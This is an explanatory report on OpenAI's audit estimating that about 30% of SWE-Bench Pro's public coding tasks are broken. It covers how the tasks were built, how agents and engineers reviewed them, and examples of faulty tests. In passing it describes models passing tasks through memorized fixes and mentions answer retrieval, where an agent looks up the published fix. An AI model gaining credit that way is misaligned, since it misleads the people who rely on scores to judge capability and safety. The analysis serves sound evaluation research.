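# OpenAI's finding that the SWE-Bench Pro coding benchmark is unreliable

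## What SWE-Bench Pro tests and why OpenAI recommended it

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark for AI coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code on their own. The data company Scale AI published it in September 2025. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

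A task is broken when its grade does not reliably show whether a solution does what the written request asked for. AI companies publish benchmark scores in their launch announcements, and OpenAI also uses them under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous model capabilities. Grading errors can therefore mislead both buyers and the people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

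### One task from start to finish

A software project keeps its history as a chain of commits, each a saved set of changes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025), the Scale AI paper that introduced the benchmark, describes searching these histories for pairs of consecutive commits where the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature. The model starts from the code in the older commit. The newer commit must include unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and check the result, which the developers wrote to confirm that their change worked. The benchmark uses these tests to grade the model's solution. The rest of the developers' change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

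A pair of commits qualifies only if some of the new tests fail on the old code and all of them pass with the gold patch applied. The tests that go from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check for the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the change, so they catch solutions that break something else. Scale AI ran every set of tests three times and discarded those whose results varied between runs.

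The paper's worked example comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to make a web page for every published book. Its import tool, BookWorm, filled gaps in book records from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and did poorly with books that carry only a 13-digit ISBN. The developers added Google Books as a fallback. To turn that change into a task, Scale AI wrote a request in three parts:

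- The problem statement reads like a bug report or feature request. Here it explains why BookWorm needs another source and what success looks like: the tool can look up a book by its 13-digit ISBN, copes with missing authors or page counts, and returns nothing when Google Books finds no match or several.
- The requirements list behavior that the tests will check, without prescribing how to write the code.
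- The interface gives the names and locations the tests expect. In this task it specifies a function `fetch_google_book` in the file `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, which takes an ISBN and returns Google's raw response, or nothing if the lookup fails. Seven more functions, classes and methods follow.

The model receives this text and the repository, the project's complete folder of code, inside a prepared software environment. A harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, lets the model open and edit files and run commands. Scale AI used an open-source harness called SWE-agent and allowed each model at most 200 turns. When the model submits its solution, the grader runs both groups of tests, which are hidden from the model. A solution earns credit only if it passes every required test. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks it passes with one attempt at each.

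The interface section exists because hidden tests call code by name. A model that wrote a correct lookup function for Open Library but named it `get_google_book` would fail, because a test that tries to load `fetch_google_book` stops with an error before it checks anything. When the grader fails a correct solution like this, the result is called a false negative. A false positive is an incorrect or improper solution that passes, for instance because the tests don't check the missing part.

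### How Scale AI built the benchmark

The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets with different rules of access.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access | Best pass rate at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11, open source | Tasks and results open to all | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
| Held-out | 858 | 12, open source | Private, kept to check for overfitting | None published |
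| Commercial | 276 | 18, proprietary | Code private, results published | 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

The 731 public tasks, or public split, are the ones that outside developers can download and run, and the ones that OpenAI later audited.

Deng and colleagues wanted tasks closer to professional work than those in earlier benchmarks. They excluded trivial edits, and the reference solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files. They also capped each repository at about 100 tasks, so that success on a single project would not be enough for a high score. The code is in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

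Their other main aim was to limit contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed to benchmark tasks or solutions during training. For the public and held-out sets, they chose only repositories under copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. They reasoned that companies building proprietary models would leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The launch post, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), states, "We use code that models haven't been trained on." The method doesn't guarantee this, because a developer could ignore the license, download the repositories and train on them. The commercial set is better protected because its proprietary code, which came from startups and Scale AI's own holdings, was never public.

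Pass rates were lower on the commercial set than on the public set, at 14.9% versus 23.3% for GPT-5 and 17.8% versus 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.1. Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the complexity of enterprise code. But prior exposure to the public repositories would also produce a gap in this direction. The two sets draw on different projects, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

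Scale AI's efforts to make the grading fair are the most relevant to the later dispute. Records of open-source work often contain too little detail to serve as instructions. One commit in the benchmark had no description, only a single line saying that it enabled the import of contacts in the vCard 4.0 format. A human writer expanded this into a full report, with steps to reproduce the failure, the expected behavior and the relevant technical standard. Annotators also removed tests that were irrelevant to the request or too broad, but the benchmark uses the remaining tests as the projects' developers wrote them.

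Fairness therefore depends on whether the writer of the request noticed and wrote down everything the surviving tests check. If a test looks for a particular error message, for example, the requirements have to give that message word for word, or the model must guess it. Deng and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a task may have correct solutions that fail the original tests and that a benchmark would ideally be able to recognize any valid solution. They also worried that so much added detail might make the tasks more prescriptive than real work.

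At launch, every model passed fewer than a quarter of the public tasks, while the leading ones scored above 70% on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. To find out why models failed, Deng and colleagues collected the full logs of failed attempts and had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each and pick one cause from a fixed list. GPT-5 had submitted no solution in 63% of its own failed attempts, almost always after trouble with its tools. Of the failed solutions that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted, GPT-5 classed 48.5% as simply wrong. The list included editing the wrong file, missing an edge case and writing invalid code, but not a faulty test or an incomplete request, and the instructions to GPT-5 did not include the hidden tests. The analysis assumed the grades were correct, so it was unlikely to expose a broken task.

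### Why the field wanted a successor

SWE-Bench Pro's design comes from SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting website. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it (the developers' proposed change and its tests). The model gets the text of the issue as its request, with no added requirements or interface.

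OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one measure of how well models can act autonomously under its Preparedness Framework. Its staff examined the tasks and found that some were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library seemed to ignore a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

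To find usable tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the request was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single reviewer who saw a serious problem could remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague requests and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the full process removed 68.3%. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous, so the 68.3% figure probably overstates the share of defective tasks.

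OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks and released it in August 2024 with the original authors. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the new one, using the best harness for each. Some of that gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but pass rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

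SWE-bench Verified became the field's standard benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts how its scores appeared in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. Its limits became clearer as models improved. Of its 500 tasks, 161 need a change of only one or two lines, and reviewers expected fewer than 10% to take an experienced engineer more than an hour. All of the code is Python and comes from well-known projects that many companies use as training data. OpenAI had cautioned in 2024 that training data taken from the internet was likely to include the tasks.

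Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro because they expected SWE-bench Verified to become less informative. In September 2025 they predicted that this would happen over the following six to twelve months. The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* cited a new version of Claude Opus that scored a tenth of a percentage point below its predecessor.

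### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

A plateau near 80% could mean either that the remaining tasks are too hard for current models or that something is wrong with the tasks. OpenAI investigated which was the case and published its findings on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

OpenAI's staff examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the request that made them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or human to solve.

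The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that require implementation details missing from the request. OpenAI called these tests narrow at the time and now calls them overly strict. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the request is for diagrams that show type information. The tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the request, so a solution that produces the right diagrams with a different function name fails immediately.

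Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for functionality that the request leaves out. OpenAI has since renamed this fault too, to "underspecified prompts". In a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the developers' pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's request describes only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

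The headline figure of 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model kept failing them. Such tasks are more likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. That share is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be in that group, since models pass the tasks that have them. Neither percentage is comparable to an estimated defect rate for a whole benchmark, such as the 30% that OpenAI later gave for SWE-Bench Pro. Latent Space overstated the finding in the introduction to its interview, where it described more than 60% of the remaining problems as unsolvable.

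Even 82 tasks were enough to explain much of the plateau. If no fair attempt could pass any of them, a model could honestly score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research who had worked on SWE-bench Verified, told Latent Space that the benchmark was starting to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a function.

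Some models did pass tasks of this kind, which led OpenAI to its other finding. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the website framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request did not ask for. GPT-5.2 had learned about this parameter from its training data. In its written reasoning, it recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it decided to include it. The two faults compound each other, because an unfair test fails a model that works only from the request and passes one that remembers the answer.

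OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. Another model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and the strongest cases were also checked to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

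All three models had already seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment in the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and the corrected line of code from only the task's identification number. But OpenAI published no overall rate of contamination and gave no figures to support its statement that models do better on tasks they have seen, so it remained unknown how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

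OpenAI nevertheless judged that further gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

### The case for SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had begun using SWE-Bench Pro before recommending it to others. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) listed a result on the benchmark's public split above the one for SWE-bench Verified. It described SWE-Bench Pro as more challenging, diverse and industrially relevant, with four programming languages instead of one. In February, OpenAI said it was building new evaluations and recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until they were ready.

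Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluation team, explained the recommendation in more detail to Latent Space. Her first reason was that SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were bigger and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, and models still had plenty of room to improve on them. Reviewers estimated that about 90% of the Verified tasks would take an expert less than an hour. She also valued SWE-Bench Pro's wider range of repositories, languages and kinds of problem.

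The remaining reason was lower contamination, the only one OpenAI reported testing itself. It ran its questioning procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found some cases of contamination, which it described as "significantly rarer and less egregious" than in SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. Watkins called the evidence very light and said it suggested that a couple of models might be slightly familiar with one or two of the source repositories.

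This supports a comparison between the two benchmarks more strongly than it supports the claim that the newer one is free of contamination. The procedure detects only what a model can be prompted to recite, and a model may benefit from having seen a fix that it cannot reproduce word for word. The result also applied only to the models available at the time. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 two months later, it added a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, saying that its screens for memorization had flagged some problems in several benchmarks of this family, including SWE-Bench Pro.

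OpenAI said much less about the quality of the tests. It had just shown that SWE-bench Verified failed correct solutions, even though three developers had vetted every task. SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tests from pull requests and similar records of past changes, and relies on human writers to make the requests and tests match. Yet the February recommendation didn't mention any review of whether they had succeeded, though it did call the benchmark "not perfect."

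Part of the explanation may be how such faults are found. Watkins told Latent Space that a bad task is much easier to spot by comparing it with a capable agent's best attempt than by reading it on its own. Few such attempts existed when SWE-Bench Pro appeared, because most of GPT-5's failures had ended before any solution reached the tests. When OpenAI published its own audit of the public split, four and a half months after the recommendation, the best models were passing about 80% of the tasks, and reviewers could check the tests against the solutions that still failed.

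## OpenAI's review of the tasks by software agents and engineers

OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag tasks that looked faulty among all 731 in the public split. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers judged each task. OpenAI wanted failures to reflect real limitations of the model and passes to reflect complete, valid solutions. This goal was broader than that of the February audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered only tasks that a model kept failing.

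| Step | Tasks | Share of the 731 public tasks | Share of the 286 flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter flagged | 286 | 39.1% | 100% |
| The agents and researcher judged broken | 200 | 27.4% | 69.9% |
| The engineers judged broken | 249 | 34.1% | 87.1% |

OpenAI reports both results as shares of the whole public split. Its summary applies the estimate of about 30% to "SWE-bench Pro tasks" in general, but the audit did not cover the 858 held-out tasks or the 276 commercial ones. Those tasks may well have similar faults, since Scale AI also drew them from commit histories.

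### The automated filter

For each task, the filter examined the instructions given to the model, models' attempted solutions, the tests that graded them, and traces of failed attempts, which record what went wrong. Attempts help because a test that accepts only one design can look reasonable until several good solutions with other designs fail it.

*OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes an example of this from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring how well AI models handle a customer's engineering work. A few weeks before OpenAI published its audit, the company was checking its own grading method, in which a language model scores a solution against a checklist without running the code. The company used this method to score 509 solutions to roughly 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Of the 509 solutions, 152 had failed the benchmark's tests but scored higher than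 the average solution that passed.

Faros AI classified each of the 152 cases and judged that 23% were working solutions that the tests had rejected for differing from the gold patch. Another 47% had the right fix but contained some incidental error, such as a broken import, so there was reason to fail them. The company also tried to detect broken tasks from disagreements between its scores and the tests, but the disagreements were spread too evenly across tasks for this to work. A promising solution that fails is therefore a reason to look at a task more closely, but it doesn't show that the task is broken.

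Likewise, the 286 tasks that OpenAI's filter flagged were only suspected of being flawed, and the two reviews cleared some of them. OpenAI's article does not specify which models produced the attempts, how many attempts the filter had for each task or what made it flag a task, so an outside group could not repeat this step exactly.

### The review by agents and a researcher

The investigator agents were based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each had access to the task's repository and software environment. The agents could open files, run the tests and study the models' attempts to find where they commonly failed.

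OpenAI gave the agents this access mainly so that they could tell ordinary ambiguity from a truly underspecified prompt. Written requests always leave something out, and a competent programmer fills many of the gaps by looking at the rest of the project. For example, a request may not state where a new setting belongs, but the omission is harmless if the project keeps all its settings in one file. The gap is serious if a hidden test requires a particular error message that appears in neither the request nor the existing code, because the programmer cannot learn the message by reading them. A reviewer who sees only the request and the tests could easily mistake a harmless gap for a serious one.

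The agents investigated each task several times, independently. A researcher then read their summaries, decided whether the task was broken and labeled the likely faults. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and made each decision using evidence that the agents had selected and summarized. OpenAI did not publish how often the researcher overruled the agents or how often repeated investigations of the same task reached the same answer, though both figures would help measure the agents' reliability.

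### The review by engineers

The engineers were experienced software developers, whom OpenAI first trained on the benchmark's purpose, the categories of fault and borderline cases. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of at least 1,430 reviews. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would have taken 3,655, which helps explain why OpenAI used a filter.

Each engineer had to judge the task from the request, the tests and the gold patch alone before consulting the transcript or the analysis from OpenAI's automated pipeline. This order guards against anchoring, the tendency to drift toward an opinion one has already seen. The engineer then assigned a label and a severity rating, which had to rest on concrete evidence, and referred disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks.

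The safeguard is only partial because the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis before recording their labels. The analysis might have swayed an engineer who was unsure about a task, and OpenAI did not publish the engineers' initial judgments for comparison. The engineers' figure is therefore not a fully independent check on the agents' figure.

The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI describes no control group of unflagged tasks. This makes it hard to interpret their judgment that 87% of the flagged tasks were broken. The result is strong evidence that the filter works if they would have rejected 10% of unflagged tasks, but if they would have rejected 60%, much of it reflects the reviewers' standards.

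The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can also change the count a great deal. In its 2024 review of the original SWE-bench, OpenAI took the harshest of three ratings, but it did not explain the rule it used in July 2026.

OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. If "flagged" refers to all 286 tasks, the total of 249 is puzzling. A task that three of the five engineers labeled "not broken" would have had that as its most common label, because no other label could have received more than two votes, even if the other two engineers chose several labels each. So at least three engineers must have chosen something else for each of the 286 tasks, and a simple majority vote would have put all 286 in the broken group, or 39.1% of the public split.

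OpenAI must then have applied some stricter rule that excluded the other 37. It may have used the severity ratings to count only tasks with serious faults. Further review of the disputed cases may also have cleared some tasks.

The sentence could instead refer to the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher had judged broken, since OpenAI uses "flagged" for that group as well as for the 286. The numbers fit together on this reading, with the engineers finding fault with all 200 and with 49 of the remaining 86, and clearing the other 37. OpenAI does not make clear which meaning it intended. On either reading, the engineers never gave "not broken" as their most common answer for a task that the agents and researcher had judged broken. This is the best evidence in the audit that the 200 tasks really are broken, although it is weakened somewhat by the engineers' access to the pipeline's analysis.

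### Where the estimate of about 30% comes from

OpenAI gives no formula for its headline estimate of about 30%. The estimate appears to be a round number between the two results, 27.4% and 34.1%, whose midpoint is 30.7%. It would amount to about 219 tasks in the public split, but it does not correspond to a particular list of tasks.

The gap of 49 tasks between the two results comes from differences in judgment. It isn't a margin of error from sampling, because OpenAI ran its filter on every public task and sent every flagged task through both reviews. The gap also leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

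The exact number of tasks that both reviews judged broken can't be calculated from the totals alone, but it must be between 163 and 200. Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, and their totals of 200 and 249 add up to 163 more than that. The overlap can't exceed the smaller total. Counting only the tasks that both reviews rejected would therefore give between 22.3% and 27.4% of the public split, while counting every task that either review rejected would give between 34.1% and 39.1%. An estimate of 30% is a moderate choice between these two ranges.

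The tasks counted as "broken" include those whose tests are so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, so a 30% defect rate does not by itself mean that a model can score at most 70% without cheating.

### Where the two reviews disagreed

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests, and misleading prompts. The first two were already known from SWE-bench Verified. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests, as in an Open Library task where the prompt shows one leading space but the tests require two.

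According to OpenAI, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories that the agent pipeline had assigned in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the kind of fault. OpenAI did not publish how often the two sides agreed on whether a task was broken, but the totals imply a rate between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports agreement in 74% of cases directly after comparing how many tasks each side had flagged, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the rate of agreement on whether tasks were broken.

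The 74% is also hard to interpret because the engineers were more likely than the agent pipeline to give a task several labels, and each additional label made a match more likely. OpenAI does not say whether a match with any engineer's label counted as overlap or whether the most common label had to match. A match with the most common label would be much stronger evidence of agreement.

Some disagreement about categories is expected because the categories overlap. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that isn't in the request, one reviewer may say the test is too strict and another may say the request should have included the name. Both would be right that a correct solution can fail. For deciding whether a task is usable, it matters more that reviewers agree on whether the task is flawed than on how to categorize the flaw.

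The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers selected as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agents' review. If each broken task is counted once, under its main fault, this difference of about 39 tasks accounts for most of the gap between the reviews, since the engineers' total was higher by 49. The remaining categories would then be close, at 24.7% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 23.3% in the agents'. This calculation is approximate because the agents' review could also attach more than one label to a task, and the 9.4% may include tasks that OpenAI left out of the 249.

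OpenAI interprets the differences as a sign that the agents' review was conservative. It thinks the agents and researcher found the same broad problems as the engineers but undercounted tasks with additional or overlapping faults. This is plausible for low-coverage tests, because the agents spent part of their effort on how attempts commonly failed, and a test that checks too little produces no failure to investigate. The engineers started by comparing the request with the tests, which is a good way to notice untested requirements.

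But the engineers may also have applied a lower bar for calling a task unreliable. Almost every set of tests leaves something unchecked, and reviewers have to decide how large a gap makes the grade unreliable. OpenAI says the engineers had the request, the tests, the gold patch and, later, the pipeline's analysis or the transcript, but it mentions access to the repository only for the agents. If the engineers did not routinely explore the surrounding code, they may have counted some gaps in the requests as serious when a model could have filled them by reading that code. The higher total would then include some fair tasks.

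The text of OpenAI's article gives percentages only for low-coverage tests. Faros AI describes overly strict tests as the most common fault in the audit but gives no figure. This fits OpenAI's explanation of why tests from pull requests make poor graders, which singles out overly strict tests. If each task is counted once, low-coverage tests cannot have been the largest category in the agents' review, because the other three categories together were more than five times as common.

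### What the filter may have missed

Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, which make up 60.9% of the public split. The agents found 70% of the flagged tasks to be broken and the engineers found 87%, but these figures don't measure what share of all the broken tasks the filter caught. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were broken, there would be about 45 more broken tasks, and the overall estimate would rise from about 30% to about 36%.

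OpenAI's figures are not necessarily minimums, though they are easy to read that way, as with the 82 faulty tasks it found in SWE-bench Verified. The true number would be higher if the review missed faults and lower if reviewers were too severe, and the audit measured neither error. OpenAI could have estimated both by adding a random sample of unflagged tasks to the engineers' queue without marking them. A sample of 100 would have added 500 reviews to the 1,430 or more that the audit already required.

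The filter was probably better at finding overly strict tests and underspecified prompts than overly lenient tests. When a test is too strict, several otherwise good solutions may fail the same check, and their failure traces all show it. An underspecified prompt can produce the same pattern. When a test is too lenient, an incomplete solution passes and leaves no failure trace, so the filter can detect the fault only by finding that the tests don't cover part of the request or that a passing solution is incomplete.

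This imbalance mattered more as the models improved. By the time of the audit, the best models were passing about 80% of the public tasks, so a filter that relies on failures had few failures to examine. The filter also read the requests and tests, and it flagged dozens of tasks that the engineers later labeled low-coverage. But the engineers could find such faults only among the tasks the filter gave them, so their figure of 9.4% may be well below the true rate.

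A much smaller review gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI's filter missed many low-coverage tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, used Anthropic's Claude to analyze 100 randomly chosen tasks. Random selection avoids the filter's bias toward failures. The most common fault in the tests was leniency, and many barely checked the required functionality. The comparison with OpenAI's review is limited because the post used a different model and its own standard for leniency.

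The audit also left out answer retrieval, in which a model looks up the published fix while working on a task. None of the four categories covers this because it depends on what the model can access through the harness, and it can happen even when the request and tests are flawless. A pass on a task that OpenAI did not count as broken can therefore be weak evidence of the model's ability.

### The missing task labels

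Ganhotra noted in November 2026 that OpenAI had published its finding but not the labels for individual tasks. Readers can check the examples OpenAI describes, such as the one with the leading spaces, but not the count.

The labels would show some of what the article leaves out, including how many tasks both reviews judged broken, what happened to the 37 flagged tasks that the engineers' total excludes, and which repositories have the most faults. Other researchers could inspect a sample of the 249 tasks and decide whether they agreed. They could also compare OpenAI's list with their own, which is a much better test than comparing percentages because two audits can both find 30% of tasks broken but flag largely different tasks.

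Model developers have a more immediate use for the labels. Anyone who had kept a model's results for each task could use them to remove the broken tasks and recalculate the score. Ganhotra argues that leaderboard publishers should provide this kind of second score whenever part of the benchmark is known to be cleaner than the rest, along with the results of any audit. OpenAI's estimate that roughly three tasks in ten are unreliable doesn't identify which ones.

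A bare list of task numbers would reveal little new information, because the public split's tests and gold patches can already be downloaded. There is more reason to withhold notes on each hidden test's unstated requirements, which would help a developer who wanted to train a model to pass it. The full results for all 100 tasks reviewed in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* are public.

### What OpenAI concluded

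In its article, OpenAI wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It advised model developers to examine results on the benchmark carefully, a milder recommendation than its earlier one to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In a short announcement, which a commenter reproduced under *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, OpenAI said more bluntly that the benchmark no longer reliably measures the coding ability of the most advanced models. It also presented the 30% figure there as a finding, though it had called it an estimate in the article.

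In February, OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified because of both faulty tasks and contamination. For the SWE-Bench Pro retraction, it cited only faulty tasks, and the article presents no new evidence about what models had memorized.

OpenAI traced the faults to the source of the tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often over long discussions, and do not intend them as self-contained exams. The description, final code and tests may each reflect a different stage of the discussion. Developers also write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, so even tests that do this well can reject a different solution that meets the same need.

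The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time. OpenAI instead called for new benchmarks built by experienced software developers specifically to test models. It argued that this would keep the tasks realistic and difficult while allowing closer human oversight. People who write a request and its tests together can check that both have the same requirements, and can design the tests to accept any valid solution.

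The audit supports OpenAI's account of the problem better than its proposed solution, because it found many faults in tasks taken from project histories but did not check whether a purpose-built benchmark had fewer. Expert involvement alone has not prevented such faults so far. Three developers had vetted every task in SWE-bench Verified, and human writers had expanded the requests in SWE-Bench Pro. In both cases, though, the experts were working with tests that someone else had written for another purpose, which OpenAI's proposal would change.

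OpenAI also concluded that AI agents are becoming useful for checking benchmarks. More capable models can read requests, tests, solutions and failure traces in much greater depth than before, and at a scale that used to be too expensive. The results support using agents to narrow down the tasks that people need to examine. They give less support for relying on agents alone, since the engineers identified low-coverage tests as the main fault in more than twice as many tasks as the agents did.

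## How a task can misgrade a solution

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the public split, defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the request passes and every other solution fails. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts mostly cause correct solutions to fail, which lowers scores. Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. Faults in the grading software can cause either error. OpenAI's article describes only one faulty task in detail, but other groups that audited or repaired the benchmark have documented many more.

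Hiding tests from the model can be fair. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a request asks for a program that reads any valid file in JSON, a common data format, the grader may fairly test it with a JSON file the model has never seen. But if the request asks for JSON and CSV, and the grader also requires a third format, YAML, the grader is enforcing a requirement the model never received.

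### Overly strict tests

One overly strict test comes from vuls, an open-source program that scans computers for known security holes. The test relies on a private helper function that isn't named in the request. Private functions are for use only inside their own part of a program, so a reasonable solution might give this one another name or do its work inside a larger function, and would then fail the test.

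The hidden test cannot run against that solution. Vuls is written in Go, a programming language that compiles the tests in a package (a folder of related code) together with the code itself. One missing name therefore prevents every test in the package from running, and the grader records a failure without checking any of the solution's results.

SWE-Bench Pro's interface section is meant to prevent this, but it may not list every name. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reproduces the full request for the Open Library task that adds Google Books. The request introduces its list as "the new public interfaces". A list of public interfaces would leave out a private helper even if a test called it, which may be why the vuls request omits one.

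One missing name is usually enough to make the tests unusable. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that grades solutions with the original projects' tests. Ding withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests that needed it no longer compiled. In published runs on the benchmark, parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name or file path failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without such a dependency. Some of that gap could come from differences in difficulty, but difficulty does not explain the result of the experiment, which removed only a name from working code.

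### Underspecified prompts

The information missing from an underspecified prompt is often about what the program should do, rather than how a programmer should organize the code.

Another vuls task is to add a way to list the applications installed on a Mac. A Mac application is a folder whose name ends in `.app`, and a file inside it contains the display name. The hidden test includes an application, `Sample.app`, whose display name the program cannot read, so the solution has to report something else.

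The request said to preserve names exactly as returned and to trim only whitespace. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness on the task, and none passed. Two of them fell back to the folder's name and reported `Sample.app`, which was a sensible reading of the request, but the test accepts only `Sample` because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending.

The repair team then added the missing rule to the request, stating that a solution should use the folder's name without its `.app` extension and leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems the team ran on the new version passed, although the hidden test had not changed. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the earlier failures, not the difficulty of the work.

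Requiring exact wording causes similar trouble. *Relic* points out that a requirement to produce an error log does not justify a grader that accepts only one unpublished sentence. Many logs would meet the requirement, and the model cannot tell which one the developers wrote.

### Misleading prompts

OpenAI describes one task in detail, the Open Library task with the mismatched spaces. It concerns a function, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that turns an entry in a book's table of contents into a line of plain text. The request specifies the exact spacing. Its example for a first chapter on page 1 starts with one space, followed by a vertical bar, the title, another bar and the page number.

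A model that follows the example produces one leading space, but the hidden test requires two. The solution then fails the whole task because of that one character, even if the title, the page number and the bars are all right.

OpenAI printed "[space]" in place of each space to make the difference visible. Web pages normally display consecutive spaces as one, so whoever wrote the request may have copied the example from a page that showed only one space.

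Sometimes a test is wrong even though the request is right. Flipt is an open-source program that lets developers turn software features on or off for particular users. It has an operator called "is not one of", which should return true when a value is absent from a list. One hidden test uses the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is true, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers had accidentally made the operator behave exactly like its opposite, "is one of", and they wrote the wrong results into their tests. They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier commit.

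This task fails a correct operator and passes one with the developers' bug, so a model that remembered the original code would do better than one that understood the request. Rewording the task could fix this only by asking the model to write the bug.

The interface section can also contradict the hidden tests. In a task from webclients, a collection of web applications, the interface says that a function takes an `Element`, which is one part of a web page, but the hidden test passes it a `Document`, which is the whole page. A solution that uses an operation available only on an `Element` will fail, even though it follows the interface.

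### Low-coverage tests

One task involves NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The model has to let people register with only an invitation token, without giving an email address. But both of the relevant hidden tests supply an email address when they register a user, so a solution that left the email requirement in place could pass.

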